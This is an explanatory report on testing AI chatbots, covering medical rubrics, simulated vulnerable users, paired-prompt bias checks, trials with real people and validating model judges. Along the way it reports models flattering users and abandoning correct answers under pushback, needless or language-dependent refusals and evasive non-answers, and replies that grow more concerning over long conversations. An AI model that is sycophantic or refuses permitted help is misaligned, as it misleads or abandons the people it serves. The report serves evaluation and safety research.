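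Each criterion in a rubric is worth between −10 and 10 points. One rubric gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections. Another deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. A reply's score is its total points, after deductions, divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a rubric for a sore throat gives 7 points for the fact about antibiotics and 5 for explaining when to see a doctor, and deducts 8 for suggesting leftover antibiotics. A reply that does all three scores 4 of 12, or 33 percent. A shorter reply that gives only the fact about antibiotics scores 7 of 12, or 58 percent.

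In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used these rubrics to test a released product. In September 2026 they typed 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google and had GPT-4.1 grade the AI Overviews. On average, the overviews earned 38.2 percent of the available points. They lost points mostly for omissions, a partly unfair penalty because the physicians wrote the rubrics for longer chatbot replies.

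Some overviews made harmful claims, which their length does not excuse. On a general check, 93.4 percent contained nothing factually incorrect. But for 2,065 overviews, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2 percent of those overviews made such a claim. One listed claim was that a patient could have blood tests every two weeks while taking a drug that might become toxic within days. A grader who only asks whether a reply "contains errors" can easily miss such a claim, so a rubric should name the dangerous mistakes that experts expect.

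Rubrics do not remove disagreement among experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians who graded the same reply on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers can therefore reduce disagreement somewhat by adding missing details, although these problems explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

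OpenAI has since released two related tests. HealthBench Professional covers clinical work and came out alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported. MentalHealthBench, released in September 2026 and developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. Neither replaces a company's test of its own product. In a 2026 discussion paper quoted by *EvidenceAgentBench*, the US Food and Drug Administration proposes testing a medical device as deployed, "and not the foundation model standing alone".

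### Long conversations with a simulated vulnerable user

Some harm appears only after several messages. To look for it, testers have one language model play a vulnerable person and talk to the chatbot, and a second model grade the conversation.

Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each simulated user one of five conditions: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. They combined each condition with one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or becoming close to the chatbot. Each of the 30 simulated users talked to each of nine models three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation lasted up to ten exchanges of a message and a reply, and ended early if the chatbot failed badly. A judge scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was.

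The scores rose as conversations went on, fastest for users with mania or psychosis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Claude models had played both the user and the judge, which could have favoured Claude. When GPT-5 took both roles, Sonnet's score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest.

The researchers also replaced the first seriously concerning reply in each conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue from there. The chatbot's behaviour was less concerning for at least the next five turns, though the average effect was small. Catching the first bad reply therefore helps, so testers should record when a conversation goes wrong as well as how it ends.

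Anthropic has published results for single messages and long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also gave its models real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly, and tested whether they could recover. The figures are the percentages of appropriate responses:

| Model | Single message with clear risk | Long conversation | Continuing an older model's conversation |
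|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

The tests used different scenarios, so length alone may not explain the lower scores. But Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 scored almost the same on the single-message test and 30 percentage points apart in the long conversations. A company that tested only single messages would have thought the older model almost as safe as the newer one.

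A simulated conversation should also begin before the danger is obvious. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which based its scenarios on documented cases of harm, found that 54.8 percent of harmful replies came in the first two stages of a crisis, when users expressed distress indirectly. A script that opens with an explicit statement about suicide would miss these replies.

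Emotional dependence is harder to grade because each sentence may be acceptable on its own. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) gives the example of "I'll always be here", which a distressed user may take as a promise. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a judge examines every turn of a 20-turn conversation and records how serious the user's risk is, whether the chatbot recognised it, and whether the reply did anything harmful, such as taking the place of human contact.

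### Testing whether the model gives way

A chatbot that agrees too readily can reinforce a user's delusion or a mistaken belief about a medicine. This tendency is called sycophancy, and it was the fault in the 2025 GPT-4o update.

To test for sycophancy, researchers ask a model questions with known answers, keep those it gets right, and then pressure it to answer them wrongly. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) does this by adding a claim that a particular wrong answer is correct, either in the first message or as a challenge after the model has answered. It uses the wrong answer that another model rates most plausible, since an absurd one would make the test too easy.

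In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed their answers in 4 to 11 percent of trials when the user only asked, "Are you sure?" and in 15 to 34 percent when the user insisted on something false. In 13 to 27.5 percent of the trials where the user insisted, the model changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. An earlier experiment, cited in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), found that asking only "are you sure?" reversed 46 percent of answers across ten models. These results show that a sycophancy rate is hard to interpret without the details of the test. They do not show a trend, because the models and tasks differed.

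Tests of the refund assistant should also include customers who are right. In one script, a customer falsely insists that the policy allows 60 days, and the assistant should hold its position. In another, the assistant has misread the purchase date, and it should change its answer when the customer corrects it. A model trained only on the first script might learn to ignore every correction.

Sycophancy in personal advice is harder to measure because there is often no known answer. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for excessive agreement in about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026. The classifier found it in 9 percent of all the conversations and 25 percent of those about relationships. The rate was 18 percent when users pushed back and 9 percent when they did not. Pushing back may not have caused the whole difference, because users did it more often when discussing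 relationships, where Claude was already more sycophantic.

Two tests of the same model can also give opposite impressions. In simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 was far less sycophantic than Opus 4.1. But when Anthropic had Opus 4.5 continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, it corrected course only 10 percent of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37 percent of the time. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher rate to training that emphasised disagreement, though testers sometimes found its disagreement excessive.

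### Paired prompts and unequal treatment

A tester can check whether a product treats some groups worse by sending two prompts that differ only in a name or a group. For example, the tester can ask a refund assistant to make an exception for a kettle bought 32 days ago, once as Claire and once as Fatima. If the assistant offers to ask a manager for Claire but refuses Fatima, the name may have made the difference.

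One pair proves little because the assistant's answers also vary by chance. Suppose the tester runs 200 pairs and the two customers get different results in 30 of them. If the name had no effect, each customer should do better in about 15. A split at least as uneven as 22 for Claire and 8 for Fatima would arise by chance only about once in 60 such tests. The tester should then try other names, because the model may associate Claire and Fatima with different religions, ethnicities and ages.

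Testers can also compare a model's replies across languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended medical questions in nine languages, with 400 replies per language from each model. GPT-4o refused no questions in English, six in Swahili and eight in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two of 3,600 overall (0.06 percent). GPT-4o's gap was small, but it would mean that some Swahili and Zulu speakers got no help with questions the model would have answered in English. Counting refusals would not show whether the answers they did get were worse.

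A model's replies may also differ with the user's age. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, wrote matching scenarios for teenagers and adults and ran 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations with ten models. Overall, the models avoided the harm being tested in only 53.1 percent of evaluations. A good reply to a 14-year-old may differ from a good reply to an adult, so testers have to decide in advance which differences are justified.

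The wording must stay the same within each pair. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured needless refusals when models took on different personas. It found that refusals also depended heavily on how firmly the prompt demanded an answer. With the loosest wording, Llama2-13B refused 74 percent of prompts in a task about judging offensive language. If Claire's request were firmer than Fatima's, the tester could mistake the effect of the wording for discrimination.

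### Needless refusal

The easiest way to avoid harmful replies is to refuse anything that sounds risky, but this can hurt people too. A parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets may ask what dose is dangerous. A chatbot that treats this as a request for help with poisoning withholds information the parent urgently needs.

Anthropic found that some people told Claude they were using AI because they could not get or afford a professional. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37 percent of Wu and colleagues' NOHARM cases, a higher share than following the advice of any model they evaluated.

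Testers measure over-refusal with harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 962 such prompts from the public set OR-Bench and 214 from another, XSTest. A model judge labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of replies labeled as either kind of refusal.

The result depends on what counts as a refusal. *HealMed* counted only replies that explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. The graders in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) also counted replies that seemed helpful but withheld the main thing the user had asked for. Under that broader definition, telling the parent only to "keep medicines out of reach" would be a refusal. A company using the narrower definition could report almost no refusals while its product gives many evasive answers.

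Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* recommends measuring harmful replies and needless refusals in the same test. Anthropic's own models rarely refused harmless messages about suicide and self-harm, with a rate of 0.075 percent for Opus 4.5. If the shop tested only for dangerous advice, an assistant could get a perfect score by answering every question about a heater with "I can't discuss safety". The shop should also check that the assistant tells the customer to unplug the heater.

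### Simulated users and real people

Simulated users let testers run thousands of conversations without endangering anyone, but they may not behave like real patients. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians review samples of their simulated conversations, and the clinicians rated only 1 percent of the exchanges "clearly artificial". The messages were therefore plausible, but they may not represent the range of people who use chatbots. The researchers acknowledge that language models may produce too little variety, and that culture, education and age affect how people describe their symptoms.

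The researchers also instructed the simulated users to provoke failures. These users may have pushed harder as a conversation went on, which could explain part of the rise in concerning behaviour. When the researchers replaced a user's message with a calmer one, the chatbot's next reply improved sharply, so the results depend heavily on how the simulated user writes. Like other red teaming, the test does not measure how often the chatbot would fail in ordinary use.

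Better simulations require evidence from real conversations. *DIAL* (2025) used anonymised conversations from a mental health support chatbot to make its simulated users more realistic. This raises a consent problem, because people in distress may write things they would never agree to share. Anthropic's tests with real conversations used only those that users had sent through its feedback button. This is more respectful, but people who press the button may differ from those who don't, and someone in a crisis may not be thinking about research when they press it.

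Human testers can also play vulnerable users. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested models through the interface for software developers, not the released products. Common Sense Media (2026), an American child safety group, tested the Claude app and website with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds, with memory on and off. It found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers tried to change the subject. In October, the group judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Such testers can find faults in the finished product, but they are still only playing the part of vulnerable users.

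Testing whether a chatbot changes how people feel or what they do requires real users. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes work with the MIT Media Lab that included a randomised controlled trial. Giving suicidal people an untested chatbot to see whether it harms them would be wrong, but leaving vulnerable people out of every study is also unsafe, because they will use the product after release, possibly with nobody watching. A cautious company could start with simulations, fix the failures it finds, and then study volunteers who are not in crisis, with clinicians able to step in.

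## Why do products that pass their tests still disappoint users?

A test question usually contains every fact the answer depends on, and the test ends when the product replies. Customers leave facts out, and they still have to understand the reply, decide whether to trust it and act on it. When a tester asks the refund assistant, "I bought a kettle 34 days ago. Can I return it?", it correctly says no. A customer who also bought her kettle 34 days ago types "can i bring back a kettle" and gets the reply "Yes, within 30 days of purchase." She drives to the shop because she read only the "Yes".

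### The same questions with and without people

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured this difference by turning exam questions into conversations. The researchers chose 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Two models, GPT-4o and the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, answered each question 50 times on their own. People recruited online then answered some questions unaided and others with help from one of the models, earning ten cents for each correct answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message but could write whatever they liked. The researchers collected 7,336 conversations.

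A model's accuracy when working alone was a poor guide to how well people did with it. Benchmarks often make the model reply with a single letter, and scores from that method differed from users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer in its own words cut the difference to 10 points, but its accuracy on individual questions was still a weak predictor of users' accuracy. The correlation was about 0.45, while the researchers would have expected at least 0.88 if people simply got the model's results.

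GPT-4o's lead over Llama also shrank, from 25 percentage points when the models worked alone to between 5 and 9 points when people used them. A shop that compared models by benchmark score might therefore pay for an advantage its customers would hardly notice.

Only 34 percent of conversations went the way a benchmark assumes, with the person entering the question almost word for word, the model answering and the person submitting that answer. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations with GPT-4o that ended in a wrong answer even though the model alone had been right all 50 times. The model gave the right answer in only 36 percent of these conversations, no clear answer in 43 percent and a wrong one in 21 percent, so the user usually had no correct answer to accept or reject. People often asked a related question that left out something important. One exam question asked which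 of four numbers could not round to 500. Someone who typed only "what rounds to 500?" would get a range and have to work out the rest. The percentages are approximate because GPT-4o itself sorted the conversations into these categories.

People also sometimes improved on the models by wording a question in a way that helped or by noticing a mistake in the reasoning. When the same person answered a question before and after using the chatbot, 54 percent of wrong answers became right and 10 percent of right answers became wrong. The chatbots were useful on balance, but people using GPT-4o usually got less out of it than you would expect from its own scores.

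### A trial of medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on decisions with more at stake. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The Oxford-led team assigned 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, and the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

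| Group | People | Model alone names a relevant condition | Model names one when talking to a user | Model alone picks the right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 340 | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 343 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 314 | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |
| Control | 301 | – | – | – |

People using the chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which is roughly the difference between 33 and 46 percent.

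The table shows that information was lost in the conversations. The models named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69 percent of the time in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 users had described only part of the scenario in their first message. Seven of the 16 added more symptoms later.

Even more was lost after the model replied. Users' final answers contained a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39 percent were relevant, so users did little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

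The chatbots' inconsistency made matters worse. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Common tests would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models medical exam questions about the same medical conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent on a topic where its users scored below 20 percent.

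The trial has limits. Its participants were acting out a written scenario and had no pain or fear to push them into asking more questions. Naming the condition also matters less than choosing the right action, because someone who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to know what is wrong. The chatbots made no detectable difference to that choice. The trial is strong evidence that a model's medical knowledge may not reach its users, but weaker evidence that chatbots leave people worse off.

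### Trials with newer models

The Oxford team collected its data between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are now old. Newer models might ask better questions or give clearer explanations, but few trials have tested this with members of the public.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (October 2026) reported on a trial offered to 5,960 American adults in the Google Health app. It compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions of an assistant that guided people step by step in preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations more comprehensive, better suited to the patient, and about equally safe. People who used the structured versions more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. This suggests that the product around the model matters a great deal. But every group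 had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether any of them is better than none, and feeling prepared doesn't necessarily mean that people made better decisions.

Outside medicine, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave beginners access to several leading models for computer-based biology tasks. These beginners beat those without the models on seven of eight benchmarks, but the models alone often did better than the beginners using them. As in ChatBench, people benefited from the AI but didn't get everything it could offer.

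*The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a larger registered medical trial in China with 6,360 participants, had people answer a diagnosis question unaided and then again with help. One group used a DeepSeek model and the other a search engine. The results do not appear to be public yet, but they may soon add evidence.

Tests without people can also make a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on judging how urgently a patient needs care. Accuracy was 63.6 percent with exam-style prompts and 70.1 percent with messages written the way a patient might write. But researchers wrote those messages, and real patients may leave out more information.

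### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so Chang and colleagues tried to build a simulated user. They trained GPT-4o on real conversations about 237 of their questions to imitate what people typed and which answer they finally chose, and tested it on the other 159 questions. Before training, the simulated user rarely made human mistakes, and its success rates on individual questions correlated only weakly with real people's (0.41 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.39 for Llama). After training, the correlations rose to 0.63 and 0.65.

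This is a clear improvement, but a correlation of 0.63 explains only about 40 percent of the variation between questions. For Llama, the trained simulator added very little, since letting the model answer alone in its own words gave a correlation of 0.61. The simulator would also need new human conversations before anyone could rely on it for a different kind of task.

Simulated patients were poor stand-ins for real people in the Oxford trial. They named relevant conditions in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than real people did, and they had trouble with different scenarios.

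The evidence closest to the refund assistant comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They gave 165 airline and shop tasks, such as changing a booking or returning an order, to 451 people and 31 simulated users. Both groups used the same customer-service agent, which ran on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded on 63.6 percent of tasks with people but up to 77.8 percent with simulated users.

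The simulated users made the agent's job easier by being polite and supplying every detail at once. A simulated customer might give her full name, email address, order number and order date in her first message, while a real one writes that she needs help with a return "under Sarah". About 29 percent of people's messages were very short, compared with 1 percent of those from a simulated user based on GPT-4o. When the researchers told one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic but its overall resemblance to people fell.

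Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The shop could run thousands of simulated returns to find obvious faults, then check whether the version that did better in simulation also does better with real customers.

### What people expect from a chatbot

Even a complete and correct reply can mislead someone who misjudges how reliable the product is. One participant in the Oxford trial explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

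In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how wording affects people's judgements of a model's accuracy. They showed people a model's answer with its explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

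The researchers then had the models open their explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. When the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people's estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models were right on only 50 to 63 percent of the questions, because the researchers had chosen many on which the models were unsure. With easier questions, people would probably have overestimated accuracy by less. The experiment still gives the shop good reason to test whether customers can tell a firm answer from a guess.

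People also judge a model's skill at one task from its performance on another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected nearly 19,000 judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds, but related questions could shift their expectations predictably.

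This matters because people decide what to ask. Vafa and colleagues define a model's accuracy in use as

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of people's questions to model *f* that are question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance, but here the mix depends on what people believe the model can do.

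Suppose one assistant can answer only questions about return deadlines. Customers soon notice and ask it only about deadlines, so all its answers are correct. A second assistant handles deadlines and consumer law but not delivery charges. Its legal answers impress customers, who then ask it about all three subjects equally often, so a third of its answers are wrong. The second assistant can do everything the first can and more, yet it misleads customers more often.

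Vafa and colleagues used a statistical model of people's judgements and found that, where mistakes have serious consequences, larger AI models could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them. People had seen a few good answers and expected too much. The AI models were from 2024 or earlier and the respondents did not hand over any work, so the finding is a reason to test current products but does not show how well they perform.

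In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, only 12 had checked what the chatbot told them and only 30 had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The sample is small, but it suggests that some people, rather than trusting chatbots blindly, ignore their advice without finding out whether it is right.

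*My AI is Lying to Me*, a study of app-store reviews that complain of invented content, links such errors to confusion, frustration and a loss of trust. The word "lying" in its title suggests that some users expect the app to know the truth and see a mistake as deceit. Testers can take realistic examples from reviews, but they can't calculate an error rate from them, just as they can't from the user ratings of New York's chatbot.

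### How to test for a mismatch

A team can start by listing what it promises users the product will do. For the refund assistant, the list might include explaining whether the policy allows a return, asking for the purchase date if the customer hasn't given it, and telling customers that it cannot issue refunds. Testers then compare the list with both the assistant's replies and the website. If the button that opens the chat is labelled "Get a refund", customers will expect more than the assistant can do.

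The promise to ask for missing facts needs its own tests. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what a patient first says and the tidy case description in a benchmark the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases. A tester can remove the purchase date from each of the shop's test questions and check that the assistant asks for it.

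The next step is to watch intended users try to complete a task. The tester should give them a situation instead of a question, because a written question tells them what to type. For example, she might hand someone a receipt for a kettle bought 12 days ago and ask him to get his money back. Afterwards she asks what he thinks will happen next. If he is waiting for a refund that nobody has issued, the product has failed, even if he says he is satisfied.

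The tester should record both what the user believes and what happened. In Zhou and colleagues' study, an automatic check compared the final state of the order database with the expected one. People judged 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The researchers conclude that the check misses much of what people care about. But some of the people may also have been wrong, since a customer who is told her refund is on its way can't see the database.

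Some participants should do the task without the assistant, as the control group did in the Oxford trial. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) uses a similar design for health searches, comparing ordinary search results with an AI overview and with a chatbot that helps people judge sources without answering the question. If customers who read the returns policy on their own do as well as those who use the assistant, the shop may not need it.

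Testers can also measure reliance. Over-reliance is the share of wrong replies that users accept, and under-reliance is the share of correct replies that they reject. Measuring either one requires tasks with known answers. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, a spring 2026 experiment with GPT-5.4, used 24 such tasks.

Suppose customers get 200 yes-or-no replies from the refund assistant, 160 correct and 40 wrong. They accept 24 of the wrong replies and reject 16 of the correct ones, so over-reliance is 60 percent and under-reliance is 10 percent. The shop then adds a stern warning that the assistant makes mistakes. Customers now accept only 12 wrong replies, but they reject 64 correct ones. Over-reliance has halved to 30 percent, so a team that measured only over-reliance would think the warning had worked. But under-reliance has risen to 40 percent, and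 the number of customers who end up with the right answer has fallen from 160 to 124.

Under-reliance, or ignoring correct advice, can do more harm in practice than following wrong advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* describes a randomised trial in which people judged how urgently a patient needed care, before and after using either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. Accuracy rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent with Ada but did not improve with ChatGPT. When Ada gave wrong advice to people who had been right, they changed to a wrong answer in only 8 of 29 cases. When it gave correct advice to people who had been wrong, they failed to correct themselves in 107 of 170 cases. Ada's makers would therefore gain more by making its good advice persuasive than by warning people about its bad advice.

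### Do users learn with experience?

These problems may fade as people get used to a product, and there is some support for this. Bean and colleagues saw users steer conversations away from a chatbot's mistakes, and one user apparently held back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions. But ChatBench participants used the chatbot for only nine questions each, and people in the Oxford trial completed at most two scenarios, so neither experiment tested what people would learn from months of practice.

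People learn when to trust an AI product only if they find out when it was wrong. A programmer whose code crashes knows within minutes that the assistant made a mistake, but a customer wrongly told that she can't return a lamp may keep it and never discover the error. Inconsistent answers make learning harder, because a user who got good advice about a headache can't tell that slightly different wording would have produced bad advice.

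Many people also use a product too rarely to learn from experience. Someone who returns one item a year may find that the shop has changed its assistant since the last time. To find out how much experience helps, the shop could invite the same customers back a month later, measure their reliance again, and test newcomers too. Improvement with practice is not enough for medical products, because a person with a brain haemorrhage may not get a second chance.

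## Who should grade the answers, and how many must be tested?

A new version of the refund assistant has answered 500 test questions, and someone has to decide which replies pass. The pass rate will depend on the grader as well as the assistant. The number and variety of the questions also affect how far the shop can trust that rate.

### Four kinds of grader

The cheapest grader is a few lines of code that check whether a reply contains an exact piece of text, such as "30 days". This works well for order numbers and prices, which have only one correct form. Its typical mistake is to reject a correct reply that is worded unexpectedly, such as "You have until 14 June." It can also accept a wrong reply that contains the expected text, such as "You have longer than 30 days."

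Professional test writers make similar mistakes. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI audited 138 programming tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently. In 59.4 percent of them, OpenAI found material problems with the tests or task descriptions, including tests that rejected valid solutions. Because the audit covered only these harder tasks, the share across the whole benchmark may be much lower.

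Experts can judge replies that no simple rule covers. For the shop, these are staff who know the returns policy and would notice if a reply left out the exception for faulty goods. Their grading is slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, as the physicians who graded HealthBench replies did.

Crowd workers are recruited online and paid by the task. They judge well whether a reply is clear or polite, and they resemble customers more than a returns manager does. But they may not notice a false statement about the policy, especially if they are hurrying. The shop could pay three workers to grade each reply and take the majority verdict. This would remove many careless mistakes, but all three might pass a false reply that sounds reasonable.

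A model judge can correctly treat "until 14 June" and "within 30 days" as equivalent for a toaster bought on 15 May, and it can grade thousands of replies overnight. According to rough figures Commey collected from earlier research, human grading costs at least $1,000 per 1,000 answers and takes days, while a model judge costs $10 to $50 and takes hours. Gerek and colleagues paid even less, about half a cent per judgement.

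| Grader | Cost per 1,000 answers | Agreement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | About $0.01 | Always agrees with itself | Rejects correct replies in unexpected words |
| Experts | $1,000 or more | Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of health judgements | Split over ambiguous criteria |
| Crowd workers | Usually less than experts | Varies with the task and instructions | Miss errors that take knowledge to spot |
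| Model judge | $5 to $50 | Correlation of 0.70 to 0.85 with people | Repeats the same bias across thousands of replies |

The shop can combine all three kinds of grader. Code can check prices and dates, a model judge can grade everything else, and experts can check a sample of the judge's grades and grade every reply that might endanger a customer.

### Agreement beyond chance

The team should compare a model judge's verdicts with an expert's before relying on the judge. The percentage of matching verdicts can be misleading. If the expert passes 90 of 100 replies, a judge that passes all 100 agrees with the expert 90 percent of the time but detects none of the failures.

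Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, *p*ₑ, if each kept their overall pass rate but handed out verdicts at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here is another judge that also agrees with the expert on 90 of 100 replies:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
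|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Expert fails | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

By chance, both would pass a reply 79.2 percent of the time (0.90 × 0.88) and both would fail it 1.2 percent of the time (0.10 × 0.12), so *p*ₑ is 0.804. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.49. For the judge that passes everything, *p*ₑ is 0.90 and kappa is 0.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 model judges with human labels and collected about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where people had picked the better of two chatbot replies or declared a tie, judges with about 85 percent agreement had a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78 if the three verdicts were equally common. The percentage leaves out comparisons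 that people called ties, and the kappa probably includes them, so disagreement over ties may account for much of the difference.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. A judge that catches 80 percent of failures and clears 95 percent of good replies has a kappa of 0.75 if half the replies are bad, but 0.51 if only 4 percent are. The team should therefore record the share of failures caught and the share of good replies cleared as well as kappa.

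### Building and validating a model judge

A judge needs a narrower question than "Is this a good reply?" The shop could ask, "Does the reply promise anything that is not in the policy?" and give the judge the customer's message, the reply and the relevant passage of the policy.

Two staff members who know the policy then independently label the same few hundred replies, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they often disagree, the criterion is probably unclear. Commey treats a kappa below 0.4 between human graders as a sign of an ambiguous rubric and one above 0.6 as substantial agreement. After the staff have settled their differences, the team uses half of the labelled replies to improve the judge's instructions and the other half to test the final judge. Using the same replies for both would make the judge look better than it is.

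Gerek and colleagues built a more elaborate judge for computer code. An AI agent studied a program and wrote a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 3. The judge checked proposed changes to the program against these criteria. It did not see the weights, because they might have influenced its verdicts. A change's score was the weighted share of criteria it met.

They compared the scores with test results for 7,291 code changes. When one change passed its tests and another for the same task failed, the judge scored the passing one higher about 83 percent of the time. They also had the judge score 500 solutions that the programs' maintainers had accepted. The average score was 81 percent, but 9 percent of these solutions scored below half. Low scores for good work can mean that a rubric includes unnecessary requirements. The shop could check for this by having its judge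 score replies written by its best staff.

A judge that works well on one kind of question may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, but ranked 20th on JudgeBench, where replies are objectively right or wrong. Norman and colleagues recommend validating a judge on at least two sets of questions, including one of each type. For the shop, its own labelled replies matter more than either public benchmark.

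### Known biases

Some judges favour a reply because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of replies in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B chose one position 69 percent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 62.5 percent. The more recent GPT-5.4 chose one position 58 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose the two almost equally often. The remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a tie if the winner changes. Judges that grade one reply at a time avoid the problem.

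Judges may also reward length. Commey cites estimates of 10 to 20 percent for this bias, but Norman and colleagues found almost no relationship between length and verdict, with correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used only one set of judging instructions, so the shop should still check its own instructions. It could add empty pleasantries to some correct replies and see whether their grades rise.

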